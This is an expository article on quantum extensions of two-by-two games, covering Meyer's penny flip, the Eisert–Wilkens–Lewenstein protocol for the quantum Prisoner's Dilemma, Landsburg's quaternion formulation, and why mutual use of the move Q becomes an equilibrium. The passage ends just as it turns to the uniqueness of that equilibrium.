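# Quantum extensions of two-by-two games

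## What are two-by-two games, and what is a quantum move?

In a two-by-two game, two players each choose one of two moves at the same time. A payoff table lists what each player receives for each of the four pairs of moves. These are the smallest games in which one player's best move can depend on the other's. Economists, biologists and political scientists use them to model conflict and cooperation.

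A quantum extension keeps the game's payoff table but changes what a move is. Each player performs a physical operation on their own quantum particle. A referee then measures both particles and pays the players according to the result. The subject took shape around 1999. *Quantum Strategies* (Meyer, 1999) described a coin game that a player with quantum moves always wins. *Quantum games and quantum strategies* (Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein) followed with a quantum version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known two-by-two game.

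### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players, by convention Alice and Bob, each decide whether to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). These are the payoffs that Eisert and colleagues used, with Alice's number first in each pair:

| | Bob cooperates (C) | Bob defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates (C) | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| Alice defects (D) | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player's best reply is the move with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Defecting (D) is Alice's best reply to both of Bob's moves, and game theorists call such a move dominant. Her choice therefore doesn't depend on what she expects Bob to do or what he promises. Bob faces the same payoffs, so both players defect and receive 1 each, although they would have received 3 each by cooperating.

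A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the table. A player who switches from it to C drops from 1 to 0. At (3, 3), either player can get 5 by defecting, and at (0, 5) or (5, 0), the player who cooperated can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players do better at (3, 3). Eisert and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe mutual cooperation as the only Pareto optimal outcome of the classical game. Under the usual definition, which Ferraris and Umanità (2026) also adopt in *Quantum game theory for 2×2 games*, the outcomes where only one player defects are Pareto optimal too, because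 no other outcome raises Bob's 0 without lowering Alice's 5. The dilemma remains, because the game's only equilibrium, mutual defection, is also its only outcome that is not Pareto optimal.

Players may also leave the choice to chance. A mixed strategy gives a probability for each move, while a pure strategy picks one move for certain. If Alice cooperates with probability $p$ and Bob independently cooperates with probability $q$, her expected payoff, meaning the average over many plays, is

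$$3pq + 0\cdot p(1-q) + 5(1-p)q + 1\cdot(1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 4q - p(1+q).$$

Alice controls only $p$, and a larger $p$ lowers her payoff whatever $q$ is, so her best choice is again to defect ($p=0$). Two players who both toss fair coins average 2.25 each, but either could raise their own average to 3 by always defecting.

Other games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, so players must randomize to reach one. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many moves has at least one equilibrium if players may mix their strategies, and *Quantum games* (Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues, 2018) gives the full proof. Meyer's coin game, discussed below, has no pure-strategy equilibrium when both players are classical.

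### One qubit

One can picture a player's decision as a coin that starts heads up. Leaving it alone means C and turning it over means D. The quantum version replaces the coin with a qubit, which is any quantum system with two distinguishable states. Physicists write those states $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$, and the general state of the qubit is

$$a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle, \qquad |a|^2+|b|^2=1.$$

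The numbers $a$ and $b$ are amplitudes, and the state is a superposition when both are nonzero. A measurement yields 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$, and it leaves the qubit in the matching state, $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$. For $0.6|0\rangle+0.8|1\rangle$, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64.

A qubit differs from a biased coin because its amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they have a phase (the angle of a complex number) as well as a size. The state $0.6|0\rangle-0.8|1\rangle$ is different from the one above, although it has the same measurement probabilities. Multiplying both amplitudes by the same phase has no observable effect, but a phase difference between them has an effect that appears when somebody operates on the qubit again before measuring it.

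The operations in question are unitary: they are reversible, and they keep the total probability at 1. On one qubit a unitary operation is a two-by-two matrix, which turns the pair of amplitudes $(a,b)$ into a new pair. Three of them are enough for Meyer's game:

$$N:(a,b)\mapsto(a,b),\qquad F:(a,b)\mapsto(b,a),\qquad H:(a,b)\mapsto\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\,\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

$N$ does nothing. $F$, the flip, swaps the two amplitudes, turning $0.6|0\rangle+0.8|1\rangle$ into $0.8|0\rangle+0.6|1\rangle$. $H$, the Hadamard operation, turns $|0\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, which a measurement would find in either state with probability 1/2. A second Hadamard gives $|0\rangle$ an amplitude of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ and $|1\rangle$ an amplitude of $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, so the qubit returns to $|0\rangle$ with certainty. This cancellation is called interference, and it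 has no equivalent for an ordinary coin, which stays random when it is randomized a second time.

A phase change alone can reverse the result. Multiplying the amplitude of $|0\rangle$ by $i$ and that of $|1\rangle$ by $-i$, an operation written $i\sigma_z$, turns $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ into $(|0\rangle-|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, up to an unobservable overall factor of $i$. An immediate measurement would still come out 50-50, but a Hadamard now produces $|1\rangle$ instead of $|0\rangle$.

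A pure quantum move is a unitary operation on one's own qubit, and there is a continuum of them. Ferraris and Umanità describe each move by four real numbers whose squares add up to 1, which leaves three free to vary. The set of these moves is called SU(2). A classical player has two moves, and mixing them adds only one number, $p$.

Most of this extra freedom makes no difference if the referee measures a single qubit right after one move. Whatever unitary a player applies to $|0\rangle$, the result is some $a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle$, and a coin that lands heads with probability $|a|^2$ would give the same statistics. Ferraris and Umanità prove that, for any starting state with real amplitudes, rotating the qubit through an angle $\theta$ with the operation $\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}N+i\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}F$ gives the same statistics as leaving it alone with probability $\cos^2(\theta/2)$ and flipping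 it otherwise. At $\theta=\pi/2$, the pure quantum move is equivalent to a fair coin toss. To get anything new, somebody must operate on the qubit again, or the game must use more than one qubit.

### Two qubits and entanglement

Two qubits have four joint states, $|00\rangle$, $|01\rangle$, $|10\rangle$ and $|11\rangle$, each with its own amplitude. If Alice and Bob each prepare $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$ on their own, the amplitudes multiply and the pair is in the state

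$$\tfrac12\left(|00\rangle+|01\rangle+|10\rangle+|11\rangle\right).$$

Every result has probability 1/4, as with two independent fair coins. Now compare

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|00\rangle+|11\rangle\right).$$

Measuring this state gives 00 or 11, with probability 1/2 each. The state is entangled, which means it can't be written as a product of separate states for the two qubits. Two qubits are unentangled exactly when the amplitude of $|00\rangle$ times that of $|11\rangle$ equals the amplitude of $|01\rangle$ times that of $|10\rangle$ (Kolokoltsov, 2019, *Quantum games*). Both products are 1/4 for the two separate qubits, but they are 1/2 and 0 for the entangled pair.

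Independent mixed strategies cannot produce the entangled pattern either. For the players' results to always match, half the time on 0 and half the time on 1, their coins must be linked. A classical link is enough. A third party could toss one coin, prepare both qubits as $|0\rangle$ or both as $|1\rangle$ depending on the result, and send one to each player. (Game theorists study private recommendations linked in this way as correlated equilibrium.) To tell such a matched pair from an entangled one, Alice and Bob can each apply a Hadamard before measuring. The table gives the chance that their results agree.

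| | Measured directly | Measured after a Hadamard on each |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent random bits | 50% | 50% |
| A matched pair, both 0 or both 1 | 100% | 50% |
| The entangled pair | 100% | 100% |

The Hadamards randomize each qubit of the matched pair separately, so the two no longer always match. When they act on the entangled pair, the amplitudes for mismatched results cancel and the state is unchanged. Kolokoltsov makes the same point with photons and polarizing filters. If both players turn their filters to the same angle, the two photons always give the same result, however far apart they are.

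When the two players measure entangled particles at suitably different angles, the correlations between their results exceed limits derived by the physicist John Bell. These limits, called Bell inequalities, would hold if each particle left its source carrying a prepared answer for every possible measurement. Prepared answers could therefore explain everything in the table, but not these stronger correlations. The players still can't use entanglement to send messages, because whatever Bob does to his particle, Alice's two possible results remain equally likely.

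### The penny flip

Meyer's game needs only one qubit. In his telling, borrowed from *Star Trek*, Captain Picard puts a penny heads up in a box. A superhuman opponent then reaches in and may turn it over, Picard may do the same, and the opponent gets one more turn. Nobody looks at the penny until the end. The opponent wins if it shows heads. This is not strictly a two-by-two game, because the players move in sequence and the opponent moves twice, which gives him four pure strategies to Picard's two. The entries are Picard's payoffs, with F for a flip and N for none:

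| | NN | NF | FN | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard: N | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Picard: F | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

One player's gain is the other's loss, and for every pair of pure strategies the loser would have done better to choose differently, so no pure equilibrium exists. Meyer gives a mixed equilibrium in which Picard flips with probability 1/2 and his opponent plays each of four strategies with probability 1/4. Each player then wins half the time. Picard works this out, agrees to play, and loses ten games in a row, which would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 against a classical opponent.

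The opponent has been using Hadamards. With heads as $|0\rangle$ and tails as $|1\rangle$, the play runs

$$|0\rangle \;\xrightarrow{\;H\;}\; \frac{|0\rangle+|1\rangle}{\sqrt2} \;\xrightarrow{\;N\text{ or }F\;}\; \frac{|0\rangle+|1\rangle}{\sqrt2} \;\xrightarrow{\;H\;}\; |0\rangle .$$

The first Hadamard makes the amplitudes of heads and tails equal, so a flip in the middle step, which swaps them, changes nothing. Leaving the penny alone also changes nothing, so choosing between the two at random has no effect either, and the second Hadamard always brings back heads. Kolokoltsov suggests imagining the coin standing on its side. *Non-Abelian strategies in quantum penny flip game* (2017) uses a more exact picture, in which the states of a qubit are points on a sphere, with heads at the north pole and tails at the south. The flip is a half-turn of the sphere about a horizontal axis, and the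 first Hadamard moves the state to the end of that axis, where the turn cannot move it.

The quantum player needs both Hadamards. If the players opened the box right after Picard's turn, and the quantum player had put the penny into $a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle$, Picard's expected payoff from flipping with probability $p$ would be $(2p-1)(|a|^2-|b|^2)$. He could hold it at 0 by choosing $p=\tfrac12$, as in a classical game. This fits what Ferraris and Umanità prove about a single rotation, that the advantage appears only when the quantum player can interfere with his own earlier move. Meyer also notes that the strategy works as an error-correcting code. If Picard is treated as noise that may flip a stored bit, the two Hadamards protect the bit completely.

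If Picard may play quantum moves too, his opponent loses the advantage, and Meyer shows that no pair of pure quantum strategies is an equilibrium. Take any three unitary moves, one for each turn. If the final state is not certainly heads, the quantum opponent could have guaranteed a win by choosing a last move that undoes the other two. If it is not certainly tails, Picard could have guaranteed a win by choosing a different middle move. The penny cannot be certainly heads and certainly tails at once, so at least one player always has a reason to change moves. If the players may use mixed quantum strategies, which choose at random among unitary moves, every two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium.

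Iqbal's thesis, *Studies in the Theory of Quantum Games*, summarizes an early dispute over how much of this is really quantum. In its account, van Enk (2000) objected in *Quantum and classical game strategies* that the winning strategy has a classical implementation, that a player with more moves naturally beats one with fewer, and that classical models can reproduce everything a single qubit does. Meyer (2000) replied that a classical model does not make the strategy classical, just as a quantum model of a coin flip does not make Picard's play quantum, and that classical models grow exponentially with the number of qubits.

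Van Enk has a point about the penny flip. Flitney and Abbott, in *An introduction to quantum game theory*, also attribute the quantum player's win to his wider choice of moves, since the game contains no entanglement. Meyer's point about scale needs a larger game, which he described in *Quantum games and quantum algorithms*. In that game, Picard picks a secret number of $n$ binary digits and answers each query with a single bit. A classical opponent needs $n$ queries to be sure of the number, while a quantum opponent needs only one. The quantum strategy again creates no entanglement at any step.

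In both of Meyer's games, a quantum player faces a classical one, and their interests are directly opposed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the players have the same moves available and could both gain by cooperating. Each player makes just one move before the referee measures, so a separate qubit is no better than a biased coin. Eisert and colleagues accordingly found that without entanglement, their quantum Prisoner's Dilemma behaves like the classical one, with both players defecting. They designed their procedure, now known as the EWL protocol after their initials, to find out what happens when both players have quantum moves and their particles are entangled.

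## How does the standard protocol turn a classical game into a quantum one?

A payoff table doesn't specify how the players' choices reach whoever pays them. In Eisert and Wilkens's (2000) lecture notes, *Quantum Games*, an arbiter gives each player a coin like the one pictured earlier, collects both coins after the moves and pays the players according to the table. The arbiter need not be a person. In Landsburg's (2011) *Quantum Game Theory*, for example, firms communicate their prices to a market, and market processes determine the payoffs.

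With ordinary coins, such details make no difference to the game. The EWL protocol replaces the coins with qubits and adds one operation before the players move and another afterwards. With $|C\rangle$ for $|0\rangle$ and $|D\rangle$ for $|1\rangle$, it runs as follows:

1. The referee prepares both qubits in the state $|C\rangle$, so the pair is in $|CC\rangle$.
2. The referee applies the entangling gate $J$ to the two qubits together.
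3. Alice receives one qubit and applies a unitary operation $U_A$ to it. Bob applies $U_B$ to the other. Neither knows what the other has chosen.
4. The referee takes both qubits back and applies $J^\dagger$, the inverse of $J$.
5. The referee measures each qubit and records C or D for each player.
6. The referee pays both players from the matching cell of the classical table.

Read from right to left, the first four steps give the state just before the measurement:

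$$|\psi_f\rangle = J^\dagger\,(U_A\otimes U_B)\,J\,|CC\rangle .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the first operation acts on Alice's qubit and the second on Bob's. The probability of each record is the squared size of its amplitude in $|\psi_f\rangle$, for example $P_{CD}=|\langle CD|\psi_f\rangle|^2$, where the first letter refers to Alice. A single run always pays one cell of the table, but the players can only predict averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice's expected payoff is

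$$\Pi_A = 3P_{CC} + 0\cdot P_{CD} + 5P_{DC} + 1\cdot P_{DD},$$

and Bob's is the same with the 0 and the 5 exchanged. The payoffs enter only at this last step, so the same circuit works for any two-by-two game.

### The moves and the gate

Four moves are enough to describe all the others:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}i&0\\0&-i\end{pmatrix},\quad X=\begin{pmatrix}0&i\\i&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

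$C$ does nothing. $D$ flips the qubit, turning $|C\rangle$ into $-|D\rangle$ and $|D\rangle$ into $|C\rangle$. $Q$ is the phase change $i\sigma_z$ from the previous section, which flips nothing. $X$, or $i\sigma_x$, is also a flip, but it multiplies both states by $i$, so it differs from $D$ in phase. Every pure quantum move is a combination

$$U = wC + xX + yD + zQ,\qquad w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2=1,$$

with real coefficients. Together these moves make up the full set, SU(2).

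In their 1999 paper, Eisert and colleagues allowed only some of them, a two-parameter set that we can write as

$$U(\theta,\phi)=\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,(\cos\phi\; C+\sin\phi\; Q)+\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\; D,$$

with $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi$ and $\phi$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The angle $\theta$ controls how far the move flips the qubit, and $\phi$ controls the phase. $C$ is $U(0,0)$, $D$ is $U(\pi,0)$ and $Q$ is $U(0,\pi/2)$. The formula has no $X$ term, so $X$ is not available to the players in that version of the game.

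The entangling gate is

$$J=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{i\gamma}{2}\,D\otimes D\right)=\cos\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\;C\otimes C-i\sin\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\;D\otimes D .$$

The second form follows from the first because flipping both qubits twice with $D\otimes D$ restores the original state. In words, $J$ puts the pair into a superposition of "neither qubit flipped" and "both flipped":

$$J|CC\rangle=\cos\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,|CC\rangle-i\sin\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,|DD\rangle .$$

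The entanglement parameter $\gamma$ sets the relative weights of $|CC\rangle$ and $|DD\rangle$. At $\gamma=0$, the gate does nothing. At $\gamma=\pi/2$, both terms have the same weight, and the players receive the maximally entangled state $(|CC\rangle-i|DD\rangle)/\sqrt2$. The pair is also entangled at every value in between, by the earlier test that compares products of amplitudes.

### Why the classical game survives inside the quantum one

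Eisert and colleagues wanted a fair comparison, so they required the quantum game to reproduce the classical one when both players use only classical moves. This embedding condition means that $J$ must commute with $D\otimes C$, $C\otimes D$ and $D\otimes D$; that is, the order of the operations must not matter. The gate above meets the condition because it is built only from $C$, which commutes with everything, and $D$, which commutes with itself.

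The condition works by cancellation. Take the phase-free moves, those with $\phi=0$:

$$U(\theta,0)=\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,C+\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,D .$$

They contain only $C$ and $D$, so $J$ commutes with any pair of them. We can therefore move $J$ to the left past both players' moves, where it meets $J^\dagger$ and disappears:

$$J^\dagger(U_A\otimes U_B)J|CC\rangle=(U_A\otimes U_B)|CC\rangle=U_A|C\rangle\otimes U_B|C\rangle .$$

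The result is a product of two separate states. Alice's qubit is in the state $\cos\tfrac{\theta_A}{2}|C\rangle-\sin\tfrac{\theta_A}{2}|D\rangle$, so the referee records C for her with probability $p=\cos^2(\theta_A/2)$ and, independently, C for Bob with probability $q=\cos^2(\theta_B/2)$. Inserting $P_{CC}=pq$, $P_{CD}=p(1-q)$ and so on into the payoff formula gives Alice $1+4q-p(1+q)$, the same as for classical mixed strategies. This holds at every value of $\gamma$, so players who avoid phases play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma however strongly the referee entangles the qubits.

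The embedding condition also largely determines $J$. A gate that commutes with both players' flips can contain only $C$ and $D$ on each qubit. Apart from an unobservable overall phase, such a gate consists of a joint part, which is the exponential of $D\otimes D$ above, and a separate rotation of each qubit about the axis of $D$. Symmetry between the players, which Ferraris and Umanità use to rule out the separate rotations, still permits the same rotation $L$ on both qubits. Eisert and colleagues have a better reason to drop $L$: it would only turn each move $U$ into $L^\dagger UL$, which relabels the quantum moves and leaves the classical ones unchanged. This leaves $\gamma$ as the only free parameter in $J$.

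If $\gamma=0$, both gates are the identity. The final state is then $U_A|C\rangle\otimes U_B|C\rangle$ for all moves, including quantum ones, so each qubit is again equivalent to a biased coin. A move $U(\theta,\phi)$ cooperates with probability $\cos^2(\theta/2)$ whatever its phase. The protocol can therefore differ from the classical game only if there is entanglement and at least one player uses a phase.

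### One case by hand

Suppose that Bob plays $D$ and that entanglement is maximal. The players start from $(|CC\rangle-i|DD\rangle)/\sqrt2$. If Alice plays $C$, only Bob's qubit changes, and the pair becomes

$$\frac{-|CD\rangle-i|DC\rangle}{\sqrt2}=-J|CD\rangle .$$

The inverse gate turns this into $-|CD\rangle$, and the overall minus sign has no effect. The referee records CD with certainty, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 5, as in the classical table.

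Now let Alice play $Q$ instead. Her move multiplies the first term by $i$ and the second, in which her qubit started as $|D\rangle$, by $-i$:

$$\frac{-i|CD\rangle-|DC\rangle}{\sqrt2}=-J|DC\rangle .$$

This time the referee records DC, so Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0, even though only Bob flipped his qubit. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, which is the first step in the argument that cooperation can become one.

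The two states differ only in phase. Without the inverse gate, a referee would measure CD half the time and DC half the time in either case, and couldn't tell $Q$ from $C$. The inverse gate turns the phase difference into a difference in the measured outcome, much as the second Hadamard does in Meyer's penny flip. The classical game also needs the inverse gate. Without it, two players who both cooperated would get CC in half of the runs and DD in the other half, for an average payoff of 2 instead of 3.

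### A joint measurement

The referee could also combine the inverse gate and the measurement into one step. Eisert and Wilkens describe it that way, as a measurement that finds the returned pair in one of four entangled states. With the gate used here, these are

$$J|CC\rangle=\tfrac{|CC\rangle-i|DD\rangle}{\sqrt2},\quad J|DD\rangle=\tfrac{|DD\rangle-i|CC\rangle}{\sqrt2},$$

$$J|CD\rangle=\tfrac{|CD\rangle+i|DC\rangle}{\sqrt2},\quad J|DC\rangle=\tfrac{|DC\rangle+i|CD\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

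In all four, each qubit on its own looks like a fair coin, so nobody could work out the record by examining the qubits separately. The referee measures them jointly after getting both back, which is how Alice's phase change could alter the move recorded for Bob. She sent him no signal, since entanglement can't carry one.

Iqbal and Abbott (2026), in *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein quantum game*, derive how the two qubits contribute. Count a recorded C as $+1$ and a recorded D as $-1$. With the sign of $J$ used here, measuring Alice's record after the inverse gate is equivalent to measuring this quantity before it:

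$$\cos\gamma\;\sigma_z\otimes I\;-\;\sin\gamma\;\sigma_x\otimes\sigma_y .$$

Here $I$ means that nothing happens to Bob's qubit, and $\sigma_x$, $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_z$ are the three standard measurements on a qubit, each with the results $+1$ and $-1$. The first term measures Alice's qubit alone. It shrinks as entanglement grows and vanishes at $\gamma=\pi/2$. Alice's record is then D if the result of one measurement on her qubit matches the result of a different measurement on Bob's, and C if it doesn't.

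The inverse gate does preserve whether the two players' recorded moves agree, although it can exchange CC with DD, or CD with DC. In Iqbal and Abbott's terms, the measurement $\sigma_z\otimes\sigma_z$ commutes with $J$. In the example above, both of Alice's moves led to a disagreement, and her phase decided which one.

The joint measurement is also what critics mean when they say the referee has changed the rules of the game.

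### Probabilities at any level of entanglement

For the two-parameter set, Iqbal and Abbott give all four probabilities in closed form. Write $c$ and $s$ for $\cos(\theta/2)$ and $\sin(\theta/2)$, with a subscript for the player. With their formulas adjusted to the sign of $J$ used here, the probabilities are

$$\begin{aligned}
P_{CC}&=c_A^2c_B^2\left[1-\sin^2\gamma\,\sin^2(\phi_A+\phi_B)\right],\\
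P_{DD}&=\left[s_As_B-\sin\gamma\,\sin(\phi_A+\phi_B)\,c_Ac_B\right]^2,\\
P_{CD}&=\left[\cos\phi_A\,c_As_B+\sin\gamma\,\sin\phi_B\,s_Ac_B\right]^2+\cos^2\gamma\,\sin^2\phi_A\,c_A^2s_B^2,\\
P_{DC}&=\left[\cos\phi_B\,s_Ac_B+\sin\gamma\,\sin\phi_A\,c_As_B\right]^2+\cos^2\gamma\,\sin^2\phi_B\,s_A^2c_B^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ or both phases to zero gives the classical game's products $c_A^2c_B^2$, $s_A^2s_B^2$, $c_A^2s_B^2$ and $s_A^2c_B^2$. At lower entanglement in the worked example, where Alice plays $Q$ against $D$, the record is DC with probability $\sin^2\gamma$ and CD otherwise, so her expected payoff is $5\sin^2\gamma$. At $\gamma=\pi/4$, she has an even chance of getting 5 or 0.

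When neither player flips, the outcome depends only on the sum of their phases. If Alice plays $Q$ and Bob plays $C$, the sum is $\pi/2$, and at maximal entanglement the referee records DD even though neither player flipped their qubit. If both play $Q$, the sum is $\pi$ and the referee records CC, the same outcome as if both had played $C$.

### Landsburg's quaternions

At maximal entanglement, the game has a much simpler description, which also covers moves outside the two-parameter set. Landsburg (2011), in *Nash Equilibria in Quantum Games*, replaces the moves with quaternions, numbers of the form $a+b\mathbf i+c\mathbf j+d\mathbf k$ with four real coordinates. The three units satisfy

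$$\mathbf i^2=\mathbf j^2=\mathbf k^2=-1,\qquad \mathbf{ij}=\mathbf k,\quad \mathbf{jk}=\mathbf i,\quad \mathbf{ki}=\mathbf j,$$

and reversing the order of two different units changes the sign, so $\mathbf{ji}=-\mathbf k$. (The $\mathbf i$ here is separate from the $i$ in the amplitudes.) A unit quaternion is one whose squared coordinates add up to 1. Since a quantum move also consists of four real numbers whose squares add up to 1, each move can become a unit quaternion.

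In Landsburg's game, Alice chooses a unit quaternion $p$ and Bob chooses a unit quaternion $q$. To find the outcome, multiply them in that order and square the coordinates of the product:

$$pq=a+b\,\mathbf i+c\,\mathbf j+d\,\mathbf k\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_{CC}=a^2,\;\;P_{DD}=b^2,\;\;P_{CD}=c^2,\;\;P_{DC}=d^2 .$$

To make this agree with the matrices above, the two players need slightly different dictionaries. For $U=wC+xX+yD+zQ$, Alice's quaternion is $w+z\mathbf i+x\mathbf j-y\mathbf k$ and Bob's is $w+z\mathbf i-y\mathbf j+x\mathbf k$. The four named moves become:

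| | C | D | Q | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's quaternion | $1$ | $-\mathbf k$ | $\mathbf i$ | $\mathbf j$ |
| Bob's quaternion | $1$ | $-\mathbf j$ | $\mathbf i$ | $\mathbf k$ |

If Alice plays $Q$ and Bob plays $D$, the product of their quaternions is $\mathbf i\cdot(-\mathbf j)=-\mathbf k$, and $\mathbf k$ stands for DC. The sign drops out when the coordinate is squared, which is why $p$ and $-p$ count as the same move. If Alice instead goes halfway from $C$ to $Q$, with $\phi=\pi/4$, her quaternion is $(1+\mathbf i)/\sqrt2$. Its product with Bob's $-\mathbf j$ is $(-\mathbf j-\mathbf k)/\sqrt2$, so CD and DC each have probability 1/2.

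Multiplying every pair gives the records for all sixteen combinations of the named moves:

| | Bob: C | Bob: D | Bob: Q | Bob: X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | CC | CD | DD | DC |
| Alice: D | DC | DD | CD | CC |
| Alice: Q | DD | DC | CC | CD |
| Alice: X | CD | CC | DC | DD |

The four cells at the top left are the classical game. Each outcome appears exactly once in every row and column of the full table, so against any of the four moves, the other player can produce any outcome they like.

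The multiplication works because any operation on one qubit of a maximally entangled pair has the same effect as some operation on the other. We can therefore transfer Bob's move to Alice's qubit, where the two moves combine into one with four real coordinates, one for each outcome. Ferraris and Umanità point out that this transfer fails when the entanglement is less than maximal, and so does the quaternion form.

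*Some properties of maximally entangled ELW game* (2012) explains the difference through the pairs of moves that leave the starting state unchanged. At $\gamma=\pi/2$, Bob can cancel any move Alice makes, so there is one such pair for every move. In the table, for example, $X$ cancels $D$ and the result is CC. At intermediate entanglement, the state is unchanged only when the players apply equal and opposite phases.

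### Conventions that differ between papers

The formulas above use $D=i\sigma_y$ and a minus sign in the exponent of $J$. Other papers use different conventions, and results don't always carry over unchanged.

Eisert and colleagues at first printed $J$ with a plus sign in the exponent, as $J=\exp(+i\gamma D\otimes D/2)$. Eisert and Wilkens use the matching starting state, $(|00\rangle+i|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$, and Iqbal and Abbott keep the plus sign in their 2026 paper. Changing this sign changes the sign of every $\sin\gamma$ in the probability formulas. It does not affect the table of sixteen outcomes, so the results about $C$, $D$, $Q$ and $X$ still hold.

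The sign does matter for some moves in between. In the 1999 paper, Eisert and colleagues recommend a "miracle move", $U(\pi/2,\pi/2)$, which they say guarantees a quantum player at least 3 against an opponent limited to phase-free moves. With the minus sign, the move earns $3+2\sin\theta$ against $U(\theta,0)$, which is never below 3. With the plus sign, it earns $3-2\sin\theta$, which falls to 1 at $\theta=\pi/2$. *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"* (2019) pointed out that the move fails in the paper as printed. Eisert and colleagues have since corrected the sign, which they describe as a typographic error, and published an erratum in 2020.

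Ferraris and Umanità use $i\sigma_x$ as the classical flip, so in their paper $i\sigma_y$ plays the role of $X$. Their gate is the corrected form, $\exp(-i\gamma F\otimes F/2)$, when written in terms of their own flip $F$, although it looks as if it has the opposite sign.

Landsburg's two papers use different conventions. *Nash Equilibria in Quantum Games* assigns $1,\mathbf i,\mathbf j,\mathbf k$ to CC, DD, CD and DC, as above, while *Quantum Game Theory* assigns them to CC, CD, DC and DD. Both start from $|00\rangle+|11\rangle$, without a factor of $i$. *Nash Equilibria in Quantum Games* combines that state with the flip $D$ given above, which can't be right as printed, because if both players flip, they restore the initial state and the referee can't distinguish DD from CC. *Quantum Game Theory* uses a flip with $-i$ in place of the $-1$, which makes the four classical outcomes distinguishable.

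## Why does cooperation become an equilibrium in the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma?

In the classical game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. This is no longer true when the other player can use the quantum move Q. At maximal entanglement, a player who defects against Q gets 0 and the player using Q gets 5, while two players who both choose Q get 3 each. Eisert and colleagues concluded that, if both players choose from the two-parameter set, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium and (Q,Q) becomes one.

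Replacing the recorded outcomes for C, D and Q with their payoffs gives a three-by-three game, again with Alice's number first:

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D | Bob plays Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Alice plays D | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 5) |
| Alice plays Q | (1, 1) | (5, 0) | (3, 3) |

Alice's best reply to C is still D, which gives her a payoff of 5. Her best reply to D is now Q, which also gives her 5, and her best reply to Q is Q, which gives her 3. Bob's best replies are the same, so (Q,Q) is the only cell in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

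The classical pair (C,C) is still not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to D and get 5. The players instead get the payoffs of mutual cooperation by both playing Q.

The players can also reach (Q,Q) by eliminating bad moves, much as classical players arrive at mutual defection. Suppose Alice plays D with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.4. She averages 3.4 against C, 2.6 against D and 1.2 against Q. Playing C would give her 3, 0 and 1, which is always worse, so C is never a best reply. If both players drop C, only D and Q remain, and Q is better than D against either move, earning 5 instead of 1 against D and 3 instead of 0 against Q.

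### Checking the whole two-parameter set

The set also contains a continuum of moves between these three, and one of them might do better against Q. To find out, put Bob's Q into the probability formulas, with $\theta_B=0$, $\phi_B=\pi/2$ and $\gamma=\pi/2$. If Alice plays $U(\theta,\phi)$, the probabilities are

$$P_{CC}=\cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\sin^2\phi,\quad P_{DD}=\cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\cos^2\phi,\quad P_{CD}=\sin^2\tfrac{\theta}{2},\quad P_{DC}=0 .$$

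Her expected payoff is therefore

$$\Pi_A=\cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\left(3\sin^2\phi+\cos^2\phi\right)\le 3 .$$

The bracket can't exceed 3 and the factor in front can't exceed 1. Both reach their maximum only at $\theta=0$ and $\phi=\pi/2$, which is Q, so any other move in the set gives Alice a lower payoff. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Bob.

The proof works because no move in the restricted set can produce DC against Q, so $P_{DC}=0$, and DC is the only outcome that gives Alice a payoff above 3. The move X, which is outside that set, can produce DC against Q. Benjamin and Hayden therefore objected in 2001 that (Q,Q) is not an equilibrium once players may use the full set of unitary moves.

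Mutual defection fails because Alice can answer D with Q, as the worked example in the previous section showed. The same formulas give her payoff against D from any move in the set:

$$\Pi_A=\sin^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}+5\cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\sin^2\phi .$$

She doesn't even need the full phase change, since any $\theta<\pi$ with $\sin^2\phi>\tfrac15$ earns her more than the 1 she gets by defecting.

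The new equilibrium is also Pareto optimal. The two players' payoffs never add up to more than 6, so if one player gets more than 3, the other must get less than 3.

### Why there is no other equilibrium

Eisert and Wilkens accept a Nash equilibrium as a game's solution only if it is unique, because players may not know which of several equilibria to aim for. The 1999 paper states that (Q,Q) is unique but gives no proof, although a short one is possible.

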